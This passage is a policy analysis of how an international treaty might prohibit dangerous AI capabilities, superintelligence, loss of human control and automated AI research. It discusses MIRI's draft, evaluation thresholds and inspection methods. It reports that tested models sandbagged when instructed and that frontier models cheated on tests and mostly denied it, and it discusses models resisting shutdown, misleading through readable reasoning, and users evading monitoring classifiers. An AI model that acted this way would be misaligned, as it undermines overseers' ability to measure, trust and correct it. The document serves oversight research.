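AISI's experience supports ignoring safeguards when judging whether a model has a prohibited capability, or at least trusting them less. It has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, although the effort varies. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to get help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. Such progress is useful against amateurs while the developer controls the model. It doesn't help with open models, because users can remove their safeguards, so a clause could count safeguards only for closed models. A closed model that relied on its safeguards to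 comply would then become illegal if its weights leaked. This would give its developer a strong reason to guard the weights, but inspectors would still have the problem of getting leaked copies deleted.

### Dangerous abilities that testers find too late or miss

A model's abilities are unknown until after training, so testers may find a violation only once the banned model exists, and by then nobody can verify its deletion. For the same reason, a capability ban, unlike a compute limit, leaves honest developers unsure whether a planned training run is legal.

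Testers may also fail to find an ability. AISI looked for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, and found that models can do it convincingly when told to. It had found no case of a model sandbagging without being told to in its test runs. But a developer with billions of dollars at stake has a motive to give that instruction, or to train the model to imitate a weaker one, which AISI found harder to detect. Detection methods that worked well on small models were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task.

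A model can also get a good score by cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, that all five cheated, and that most didn't admit it when asked. A model that passes by cheating may lack the skill the test was meant to measure, so inspectors would have to read the records of test runs before declaring a violation.

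The Beijing statement deals with this uncertainty by making developers show that their systems won't cross the lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that a later IDAIS meeting in Venice called for developers to demonstrate this to their own governments. The OECD post compares this to nuclear power, where an operator must prove a very low probability of failure before starting a reactor. The post considers whether developers of today's language models could prove such a thing and concludes that "probably they cannot."

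If the post is right, the burden of proof largely determines how much the treaty bans. When inspectors have to prove that a model is dangerous, models whose abilities they missed stay legal. The same clause could stop nearly all large general-purpose models if developers instead have to prove that a model is safe, at least until somebody invents a better method of proof. Supporters of a broad halt may want that result, but it would surprise a government that signed to ban a few specific dangers.

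### Removing one skill from a general model

A developer might comply by removing only the banned ability, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. AISI mentions early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while preserving harmless ones, but says it is unclear how precise the method can be.

In October 2026, Moonshot tried to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model failed twice as many tasks as before, but it kept about five-sixths of its improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33 per cent.

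This is probably because hacking is mostly programming. To find a flaw in a program, a model needs to read code, predict what it will do and try out changes, and it learns all of this from ordinary software. Filtering may work better in biology, where dangerous work depends more on particular facts, so a single hacking test is weak evidence about how well filtering would work for pathogens. In either field, people who download an open model can train it on the material the developer left out.

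Programming skill can also restore abilities that a treaty has removed elsewhere. Some developers of specialised biological models withhold details of how they built them, partly to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a new evaluation of whether general coding agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. AISI expects the agents to get better at this. If they can do it, banning the specialised tools but allowing the agents would achieve little, while banning both would take away something software companies use every day.

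### Warning levels and tests during training

Supporters of capability limits reply that inspectors could test the copies of a model that developers save during training and stop the run if dangerous abilities were growing, as the MIRI draft already allows. Treaties can also set a warning level well below the prohibited one, as the nuclear treaties did by setting inspection thresholds below the 150-kiloton limit. The experts at The Future Society's meeting discussed "capability-based stop-gaps" of this kind, which would automatically bring in stricter limits at certain milestones. They did not define the milestones and noted that any choice would be somewhat arbitrary.

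The Palisade results suggest how much warning there might be. If the warning level for replication were a score of 10 per cent and the prohibition 30 per cent, excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4.5 would have triggered the warning in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 would have exceeded the prohibition three months later. GPT-5.1 scored zero in November 2025 and GPT-5.4 scored 33 per cent in March 2026, so none of the OpenAI models that Palisade tested would have triggered the warning before one exceeded the prohibition. Inspectors might have caught the rise in between if they had tested saved copies often enough.

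Testing for the separate steps of replication would give earlier warning than testing for the full sequence. Scores on RepliBench rose over more than two years, and models that never produced a working copy in the Palisade tests still often broke into the target machine. A treaty could require inspections when a model becomes good at any two steps, but prohibit only the full sequence. This warning level would also cover a large number of harmless products, because many useful agents can buy computing time or install software.

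Another possible trigger is a model's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks it can complete, developed by the nonprofit METR. Researchers estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, then find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon gives inspectors one number that rises fairly steadily and lets them compare models that work in quite different ways. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its earlier estimate of 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models did substantially better than either trend predicted.

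If a treaty required inspections of models with a time horizon of 10 hours and prohibited those above 100, time horizons would have to double about 3.3 times between the two thresholds. That would take roughly 27 months at the slower rate and 16 at the faster one. But a time horizon measures how long tasks would take a skilled person, not how dangerous they are, and a task that takes a hundred hours, such as bookkeeping, can be harmless. Uuk and colleagues similarly point out that METR's studies mostly cover programming and technical tasks and don't show that a model can do dangerous work in other fields. Time horizons are therefore better for choosing which models inspectors should test for the ability to replicate or help with weapons than for choosing which models to ban.

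Tests during training also can't find abilities that people add later with better tools or further training. Inspectors could leave a margin, for example by prohibiting any model that comes within 10 percentage points of the dangerous level. That is about the gain AISI's staff achieved in two weeks. A larger margin would cover more later improvements but also ban more models that never become dangerous.

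## Prohibiting superintelligence or loss of human control by name

A treaty could ban superintelligence, or AI that people can no longer control, however someone builds it. Drafters might choose this if they doubt that anyone can pick the right tests in advance. In principle, the ban would cover methods nobody has invented yet, and ministers and voters could see what the treaty is for. But inspectors have no way to measure superintelligence, and people who want to ban it describe it in different ways.

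### A petition that leaves the object open

The best-known call for such a ban is the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025. The statement proposes "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It has more than 71,000 signatures.

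Most of that sentence is about when to lift the ban. It identifies what is banned only as "superintelligence", which the organiser explains in two ways. A note above the Statement describes AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), uses "most cognitive tasks". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) paraphrased the term as AI "vastly more capable than humans". The discrepancy is tolerable in a petition, but in a treaty, a system that outperformed everyone at 60 per cent of cognitive tasks would be illegal under the press release's wording and legal under the note's.

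"Development" is just as open to interpretation. Moskowitz (2025), a commentator on AI, reads the Statement as prohibiting anything with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence. In law, a proximate cause is one close enough to a result that the person behind it can be held responsible. That would cover the last training run before superintelligence but probably not a research paper from five years earlier.

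The chance still depends on a forecast. Moskowitz points out that the Statement's most vocal critics don't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so in their view the ban would hardly affect AI development for now. Under the same clause, a regulator who shared that view would let every planned run go ahead, while one who expected superintelligence next year might stop them all.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher and signatory, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures. A licensing law could fit that description.

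### The MIRI definition and its presumption

Article I of the MIRI draft prohibits states from developing or seeking to develop superintelligence "by any means". Article II defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond humans in cognitive performance that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Scher and colleagues use the more familiar definition, which refers to all cognitive tasks, in their introduction but not in the treaty text.

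This definition is closer to the harm than the Statement's. It covers any system able to destroy humanity, including one that does poorly at unrelated tasks or obeys its operators. But nobody can test whether a system has that ability. The ability also depends on conditions outside the system, such as how well countries can contain an epidemic, so the same model might be legal in one decade and illegal in another.

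The draft makes the definition workable with a presumption, a legal rule under which proof of one fact stands in for another that is harder to prove. It works in four steps:

1. Article IV limits the computation that a training run may use.
2. Someone exceeds a limit without authorisation from the treaty's technical body.
3. The parties assume that the project aims at superintelligence.
4. Seeking to develop superintelligence breaches Article I, so the project is a breach even though no superintelligence exists and nobody has shown what the developer wanted.

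According to MIRI, a state has five days to respond to an inquiry. If the Executive Council confirms a violation, it can call for sanctions or require the state to give up AI hardware. Article XII also lets states act on credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence. That evidence could include a count of arithmetic operations. In an emergency, or once other means have failed, states may use targeted cyber or military force.

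The presumption is arguably fair because the limits are public, the developer's own software counts the operations, and anyone with a good reason to exceed a limit can ask permission first. Only the developer knows the real purpose, and a cheating state could always claim an innocent one. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with the same problem by requiring the type and quantity of a chemical to fit its stated purpose.

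As a description of what people intend, though, the presumption would often be wrong. Suppose a hospital group spends 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a diagnostic model without waiting for its exemption. For the treaty's purposes, it is now trying to build a machine that could destroy humanity. The draft states no way to rebut this, whereas the EU lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk. A drafter could add a rebuttal without making the run legal:

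> A run that exceeds a limit in Annex A without authorisation breaches this Agreement, whatever its purpose. The Parties shall also presume that the run was an attempt to develop artificial superintelligence, unless the responsible Party halts it, opens the site, code and data to inspectors within five days, and shows that the run had another purpose.

Under this version, the hospital group still has to stop, but its government can avoid the harsher accusation by letting inspectors in. A state with a secret project would find it much harder to do the same.

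Since Article IV already bans the large runs, it is reasonable to ask why the treaty needs to define superintelligence at all.

| Case | Does the presumption settle it? | What the definition adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised training above a limit | Yes | Only a graver accusation |
| A new method that needs far less computation | No | A reason to call the project illegal before anyone lowers the limits |
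| Research into better methods | No | A direction: Article VIII restricts work that leads "toward superintelligent performance" |
| A project in a state outside the treaty | Doubtful, because that state never accepted the limits | Grounds for action under Article XII |
| A proposal to change the limits | No | The purpose against which to judge the new figure |

The definition matters mostly for projects that the numerical limits don't cover, where the presumption doesn't apply. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council must decide whether a small, unusual project is an attempt at superintelligence, and the United States and China each have a veto there. Unless the final text excluded the accused state from the vote, either country could block a finding against itself. Whether a project exceeded a numerical limit is less open to dispute, which is probably the best reason to keep the presumption.

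### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Many people would set the line earlier, at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI at about human level. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* explains why "human level" is a poor legal standard. People's abilities at any given task vary enormously, so there is no single level to compare with. An AI system that matches people on average will also be far above them at some things and well below them at others.

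Contracts have the same difficulty. The essay mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that brings OpenAI $100 billion. An accountant could check that figure, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the AI is.

Aguirre instead reads the letters A-G-I as autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is acting without much supervision, generality is the breadth of tasks a system can take on, and intelligence is competence at those tasks. On this view, the most acute risks come from systems high in all three.

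| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | In the danger zone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High at driving | No |
| Reliable but limited personal assistant | High | High | Modest | No |
| Expert adviser that only answers questions | Low | High | High | No |
| System that could run a company by itself | High | High | High | Yes |

This protects permitted activity better than a test of intelligence alone, because a developer can keep a very capable system outside the zone by making it narrow or passive. But a passive system is easy to make active. Aguirre notes in his survey of AI abilities that a language model becomes an agent when someone adds a software wrapper that lets it take actions. The adviser in the third row could move to the fourth without any change to its weights, so a drafter would have to apply the test to the whole system and repeat it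 when the software changes.

Aguirre relies on compute caps for the direct ban and uses the three-part definition to decide who faces strict liability, which means paying for harm without anyone having to prove fault. *Keep the Future Human* would treat creating and running systems that meet the definition as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a category that American law applies to things like explosives. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow, passive or safely controllable, and judges could halt activities that clearly endanger the public.

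A vague boundary causes fewer problems in a liability rule than in a ban. Under a liability rule, a developer near the boundary can buy insurance, limit the system's autonomy, or dispute its classification in court. Under a ban, the developer would need to know before training began whether the system was prohibited, but the essay describes its categories as points on continuous scales. If a treaty used the three-part test to define what it prohibits, an annex would need to set a threshold for each property.

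### Superhuman at mathematics and level at forecasting

The results of 2026 show how uneven AI progress can be. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to hard problems, which OpenAI released in October. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. Mathematicians had sought one since 1859. Specialists had tried for years or generations to prove these statements, so it is fair to call the systems superhuman in parts of mathematics.

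In forecasting, however, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) found a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting programs on questions from May to August. Tying with a strong human team doesn't meet a definition of superintelligence that requires AI to beat everyone.

Suppose an annex listed 1,000 cognitive tasks and an AI system beat the best human at 990 of them. A ban on AI superior at "all" tasks would allow the system. A ban that said "essentially all" would probably prohibit it, but the parties would first have to agree on a percentage. A ban that said "most" would prohibit any system that beat the best human at 501 or more of the tasks.

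The choice of tasks would matter as much as the percentage. If most of the tasks were mathematics problems, a system could pass the "most" test while doing little else well. If the treaty required superiority at every task, a developer could comply by leaving the system bad at just one, such as solving crosswords.

A ban that waited until a system beat every human at "all cognitive tasks" might apply too late, because a system can be dangerous without being good at everything. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before AI can automate AI research, because such systems could then improve quickly, and AI could reach that point long before it meets the "all cognitive tasks" standard. The ban might also never apply, since humans might keep some advantage indefinitely.

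More expert meetings may not produce an agreed definition of AGI. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how people talk about AGI, argues that people disagree about what it means because their values conflict. Someone worried about jobs will focus on economically useful tasks, while someone worried about losing control will care more about planning and deception. Treaty negotiators would have to agree first on which harm to prevent, then list the tasks relevant to it.

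### Human control as a treaty standard

A treaty could instead prohibit the loss of human control by name, whatever kind of system causes it. On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain wants to turn this into a "Manchester Compact" when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. One is that AI does what people want, and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks, and keeping AI beneficial and away from bad actors. None of the four bans a kind of AI, but a drafter could rewrite the first so that it does.

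A prohibition based on loss of human control does not need to define intelligence. It would cover a mediocre agent that had spread beyond its operator's control, but not a highly capable theorem prover that stops when told to.

The difficulty is that the clause's scope depends on what "always" and "control" mean. In a letter to Burnham the day before he spoke, quoted in Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026), the leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also warned that there is no reliable evidence that current techniques can make more capable systems safe. If control means that a model does what its developers want every time, nobody controls today's models, and the clause would ban them all. If it means only that the operator can switch the model off,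 most commercial services would already comply.

Between these readings, a drafter could take the guardrail apart and test the pieces:

- **AI does what people want.** Inspectors can look for failures, but no number of tests covers every situation.
- **People can tell when it goes wrong.** Inspectors can stage misbehaviour and count how often the operator's monitoring catches it.
- **People can step in.** Inspectors can order a shutdown without warning and time it.

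A clause based on shutdown might forbid anyone to run "an AI agent that its operator cannot stop, together with every copy, within ten minutes of an inspector's order". The ten-minute limit is a placeholder. Inspectors could use a drill to check compliance before any harm occurred, but the drill would provide weaker evidence for the systems of most concern, since a model might stop in a drill and resist when shutdown would interfere with its goals.

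A drafter also has to say who must be in control. A government that used perfectly obedient AI to suppress its opponents would satisfy Burnham's principle. The principle addresses loss of control, but addressing misuse or concentrated power would require other clauses.

### Kilograms, kilotons and annexes

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, the lawyer's forum post that asks for exact limits on dangerous abilities, raises a general legal objection to banning a result by name. It accepts that ordinary law is full of vague terms and that society survives when a court wrongly calls a murder manslaughter, but argues that a ban meant to prevent extinction has no room for such errors. It also expects companies to treat a vague ban as multinationals treat tax law, staying technically legal while achieving perhaps 80 per cent of what the law was meant to stop.

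The post cites nuclear and missile rules as precedents, including the figures of 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most states to acquire nuclear weapons, specifies no weight for either material. The figures come from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses them to plan inspections. The comprehensive test ban likewise doesn't define "nuclear explosion", although a separate treaty specifies a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests.

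Nuclear law therefore also supports the usual reply to the objection, that a treaty can state its aim broadly and leave measurement to annexes. Scher and colleagues cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for this and say their own figures might not belong in the final agreement. In their draft, the technical body can update most definitions, but a fundamental change needs a formal amendment.

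An annex solves the drafting problem, but the figures in an AI annex would be guesses. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, whereas nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AGI, as one commenter on the post observes.

A precise definition can also fail to identify what is dangerous. Another commenter cites the US ban on assault weapons, which listed features in detail but, in the commenter's view, was largely about how guns looked, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. A reader commenting on *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* on its author's site proposed banning models expected to score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Models had already passed that threshold when the reader proposed it. *Keep the Future Human* reports that leading models were scoring about 90 per cent in early 2025. A high score on academic questions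 also doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

Other commenters would accept more vagueness. One suggests starting with a broad ban and narrowing it as knowledge improves, so that the early mistakes would be bans on harmless projects. Another would prohibit every system unless it can be verified to be incapable of becoming AGI. A critic replied that, by the same logic, a glass of tap water would count as a nuclear weapon.

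According to a commenter in Tokyo, Japan's tax authority takes a third approach. It keeps some legal boundaries ambiguous, publishes non-binding answers to companies' questions, and punishes those who exploit loopholes in bad faith. An AI treaty body could issue similar opinions on planned projects. But the Japanese system relies on a single authority that companies take seriously. A council of two rivals with vetoes would find it easier to enforce the spirit of a treaty against other countries than against its own members.

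A treaty with both a broad aim and exact annexes needs a rule for when they conflict, because a project might stay under every limit and still look like an attempt at superintelligence. In the Chemical Weapons Convention, the definition prevails over the schedules. An AI treaty that relied on its annexes alone would miss new methods, but if the broad aim always prevailed, a developer could comply with every limit and still be punished. The treaty could let the technical body stop such a project at once, and reserve penalties for developers who had concealed it or ignored the order to stop.

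## Prohibiting techniques, architectures and automated AI research

A project can stay under every compute limit and still bring superintelligence closer, by finding a way to train better models with the same computation. To prevent this, a treaty would have to restrict methods as well as machines. Three kinds of clause could do it:

- A list of banned techniques names methods that nobody may use or study, and leaves everything else legal.
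- A list of approved techniques names the only methods that developers may use, so a new method is illegal until someone approves it.
- A ban on automated research restricts who does the work, by forbidding people to hand AI research over to AI systems.

A list of banned techniques can't include methods that nobody has invented yet, a weakness it shares with the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A list of approved techniques bans new methods until they are approved, but this also delays harmless ones. The MIRI draft combines a broad description of forbidden research with a list of approved techniques. It has no separate clause on automated research, an omission that matters more now than when MIRI published the draft in 2025.

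### Article VIII and the list of approved techniques

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It names four kinds: better methods for training general-purpose systems, methods for training outside monitored sites or evading the compute limits, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. The technical body's Research Controls division classifies each restricted activity as controlled or banned. States must monitor controlled research and give the division access to it. They must not do banned research and must prevent anyone in their jurisdiction from doing it.

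Under the draft, states also may not assist banned research, including by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues made the list long so that nobody could avoid the ban by dividing a project between countries. If a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, all three states are responsible.

The inspectors who approve training runs above 10²² FLOP check the code against the list of approved techniques. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, explains that this can help detect restricted research done elsewhere. A covert team could test ideas on a small hidden cluster, but it would probably want a large data centre to use them, and inspectors monitor the large ones. An unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that someone had done restricted research. The check can't catch a team that also trains on its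 own hidden chips. It is also weak at detecting improvements in training data, which can make a model better without changing the code.

The drafter has to choose how precisely the list of permitted techniques describes each one. An entry as broad as "neural networks" would permit almost anything, while an exact specification would make every small adjustment illegal. The MIRI draft partly avoids the problem by letting the technical body approve a set of small changes in advance for each run.

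Scher and colleagues give three reasons why a compute limit fails without these rules. Steady progress makes permitted runs more capable every year, a single discovery can make them more capable with little warning, and a different approach to AI might succeed with far less computation. People learn from much less data than today's models need, which suggests much more efficient methods exist. Article VIII therefore isn't limited to machine learning, and the technical body could extend its restrictions to brain-inspired AI or to systems built from hand-written rules. The article also covers chip design, because more efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide.

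Much of this research needs little equipment. Scher cites an analysis that found developers had worked out about half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Experiments that small fall below the MIRI draft's thresholds for declaring chips and reporting training, so its compute rules alone would not cover them. Developers would still eventually need larger tests, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale.

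### A better training method for medical models

Suppose researchers at a hospital group find a way to train a chest X-ray model with a quarter of the usual computation, and want to publish the method. Article VIII permits and encourages research on medical diagnosis, as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. But it restricts better methods for training general-purpose systems if they would "dramatically reduce" the computation required. Read literally, the article permits the hospital's method, because the researchers designed it for medical models. If other developers could use it to train a chatbot, though, publishing it would reduce the computation needed to train general-purpose systems, which the article is meant to prevent.

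The right answer depends on why the method works. It might rely on chest X-rays showing the same organs in roughly the same places, in which case it wouldn't help train a language model. Or it might be a better rule for adjusting a model's weights after each example, which could help in training almost anything. The researchers may not know which, because they have tried it only on X-rays. To find out, someone would have to test it on a general-purpose model, and that test could be restricted research.

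If the Research Controls division classified the method as banned, the group would have to stop working on it and could not publish or teach it. Under the draft, each state must set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries like this one. But if the researchers had already posted their paper online, nobody could recall it, and the list of approved techniques would give only partial protection, because a run that used to take 3 × 10²² FLOP would now take 7.5 × 10²¹, below the level at which inspectors check the code.

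A drafter could make the boundary clearer with a clause like this, in which the deadline is a placeholder:

> Research on a training method is application-specific only if the method depends on features of that application's data or task. Where this is uncertain, the researchers shall submit the method to the Research Controls division before publication, and the division shall rule on it within 60 days.

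The clause would also need to specify what happens if the division misses the deadline. Automatic approval would protect researchers from delay, but it would let dangerous methods through whenever the division had too much to read.

### Ruling out some designs and favouring others

Some drafters may want to prohibit designs that people can't supervise. Today's reasoning models work through hard problems by writing intermediate steps in ordinary words, which developers can read for signs that a model is planning to cheat. A model could instead pass a few thousand numbers from each step to the next. This could be more efficient, because those numbers can carry far more information than a word, but people couldn't read them directly.

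A clause that banned any model that "reasons in a form humans cannot read" would cover every current language model, because each one does many calculations before it produces a word and stores some of the results for use in later words. A workable clause would instead limit how many calculations a model can do in sequence before it has to write something readable. An inspector could check this from the model's design before training began, which is a considerable advantage over a capability test. But readable steps may leave out the real reasons for an answer, so a model could comply and still mislead its supervisors. The clause would also need an exception for systems that don't reason in words, such as AlphaFold.

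A treaty with a list of approved techniques may not need a separate ban on unreadable designs, since the technical body could leave them off the list. Developers could still use them in training runs too small for the list to cover.

Other proposals would steer developers towards systems that don't act on their own. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for example, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict instead of pursuing goals. The distinction would be hard to maintain in law, because added software can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent. Restricting developers to such models would also do little to slow AI research, since a model could still suggest a hundred experiments and a simple program could run them.

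A treaty could also favour narrow models by limiting what developers teach them. Scher suggests that code might make up no more than 5 per cent of a model's training data, and that the finished model must score below a set level on tests of AI research. Under that cap, a model trained on as much data as DeepSeek-V3 could still learn from 740 billion tokens of code, and a developer could easily include more by adding ordinary text. Scher also acknowledges that testers can't yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do.

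### How much AI research AI systems already do

In September 2026, AI Safety Connect and other civil society groups urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026) notes that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and asks governments to use these limits as the basis for a common threshold that independent bodies verify. In the United States, Representative Ro Khanna plans to go further with a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). Both proposals need a way to tell when self-improvement has begun.

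Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee it, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None of the work reached full autonomy, but AI at least collaborated with people in more than 90 per cent of it.

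"Led" here means that the AI completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that this doesn't require the person to understand the result. The measure also relies on a company's own model to rate that company's work, so a treaty body would have to repeat the measurement with independent raters.

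To study speed instead, the nonprofit METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

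The two measurements together suggest that a ban on AI-led research would leave much of the acceleration in place. If the 26 per cent were also a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly, the company would finish the same work in 74 per cent of the time, or only about 1.35 times as fast. If the true speed-up is closer to 2 times, much of it probably comes from work that people and AI do together, which such a ban would permit.

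People still have an advantage in some of METR's broader tests. In METR's original results, the time horizons of leading models doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People may therefore be needed to choose research questions for longer than they are needed to write code.

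### Between a coding assistant and a self-improving system

No obvious boundary separates a program that completes a line of code from one that designs its own successor, so the drafter has to choose from at least four possible boundaries.

| What the clause would forbid | What an inspector would examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI improving AI without human approval | Records of who approved each experiment | People can approve work they haven't read |
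| AI making research more than twice as fast | Test results, computing power and staff records over time | The breach shows only afterwards, and estimates vary widely |
| Research that no responsible person can explain | Interviews with the people responsible | Inspectors must be experts themselves |
| AI research by models less than, say, six months old | Logs of which model did which work | Older models may be capable enough |

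The Beijing statement on red lines drew its boundary at human approval and assistance, while Anthropic's safety policy uses speed. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that Anthropic's threshold applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. If specialists with unusually good access can't settle whether a company has crossed the threshold, two rival governments are unlikely to agree on it. A speed threshold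 would be more useful for deciding when to increase inspections.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly. An auditor would pick a piece of research, such as a change to the training method, and question the people responsible, who would have to answer without help from AI. Together they would need to understand its design and what the code does in detail, but they would not have to explain a model's inner workings, which nobody understands well. If they failed, they would have to stop that work and any release that depended on it until they could pass. Repeated failures would cost the whole unit its authority to release models. A treaty could turn this into a prohibition:

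> No Party shall permit the use of AI systems to carry out research on training general-purpose AI models unless a named person has approved each experiment and the people responsible can explain its purpose, method and result to an inspector without AI assistance.

This clause would permit a coding assistant whose suggestions a programmer reads, and an agent that tries 200 training settings overnight, provided the staff can explain the comparison and its results. It would forbid a system that chooses its own questions and changes the next model before the staff understand what it has done. The Decoder reports that checking AI-written code is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, so the clause would slow research considerably. People who want a slower pace would welcome that, but a company under pressure from competitors would have a strong reason to coach its staff for the interviews.

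Bodkin and colleagues also mention a proposal to make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they grow by a factor of about 2.8 in six months, so a six-month delay would limit researchers to models that can manage tasks just over a third as long as the newest models can. Inspectors could check a model's age more easily than a person's understanding, but research would keep accelerating as each new model became old enough to use.

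These distinctions matter most in an agreement that lets frontier research continue under human control. A treaty like MIRI's would need them less often, because it would ban research that advances general capabilities no matter who does it.

### What an inspector could see if the work is only inference

An AI system that reads papers, proposes ideas and writes code is doing inference, and only the experiments that test the ideas need training. Inspectors at a declared data centre can often distinguish training from inference, because today's training methods need much faster connections between chips than inference does. But they can't use the same measurements to tell whether a model is writing code for an online shop or for a new training algorithm, since both are inference.

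Inspectors would therefore have to examine the content. Scher suggests automatic classifiers that read users' requests and the models' answers and tool use, and pass only suspicious cases to people. AI companies already use such classifiers to look for misuse, so extending them to detect AI research should be fairly easy. Scher thinks a company would find it much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that its monitoring covers everything. Users could also disguise their work, for example by splitting it into requests that each look harmless.

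The volume of activity to monitor would also be large. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026, and its monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Another system flags around 100,000 conversation records a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. Forbidden research would be harder for a classifier to identify than the dangerous actions these systems look for, especially at a company whose permitted work is similar.

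Inspectors would see nothing that runs on undeclared chips. A few chips are enough to run a frontier model, so a cluster small enough to escape the MIRI draft's rules could run an AI researcher and test some of its ideas. Scher and colleagues left existing models in use partly because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that these models could advance superintelligence much through inference. METR's findings make that assumption doubtful for the best models of late 2026. A drafter who no longer accepts it could limit declared chips to approved models and try to stop the weights of models capable of research from spreading, but neither measure would affect a copy that someone already held in secret.

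Inspectors inside a company can see far more, though they may not be able to share what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep secrets that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. A treaty could copy that arrangement, but a government would then have to trust a finding about its rival without seeing the evidence.

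Companies could also report less sensitive figures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of labour, and how often AI systems subvert the process. A sudden change in these figures wouldn't prove a violation, but it would help inspectors decide where to look.

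### Precedents for restricting research

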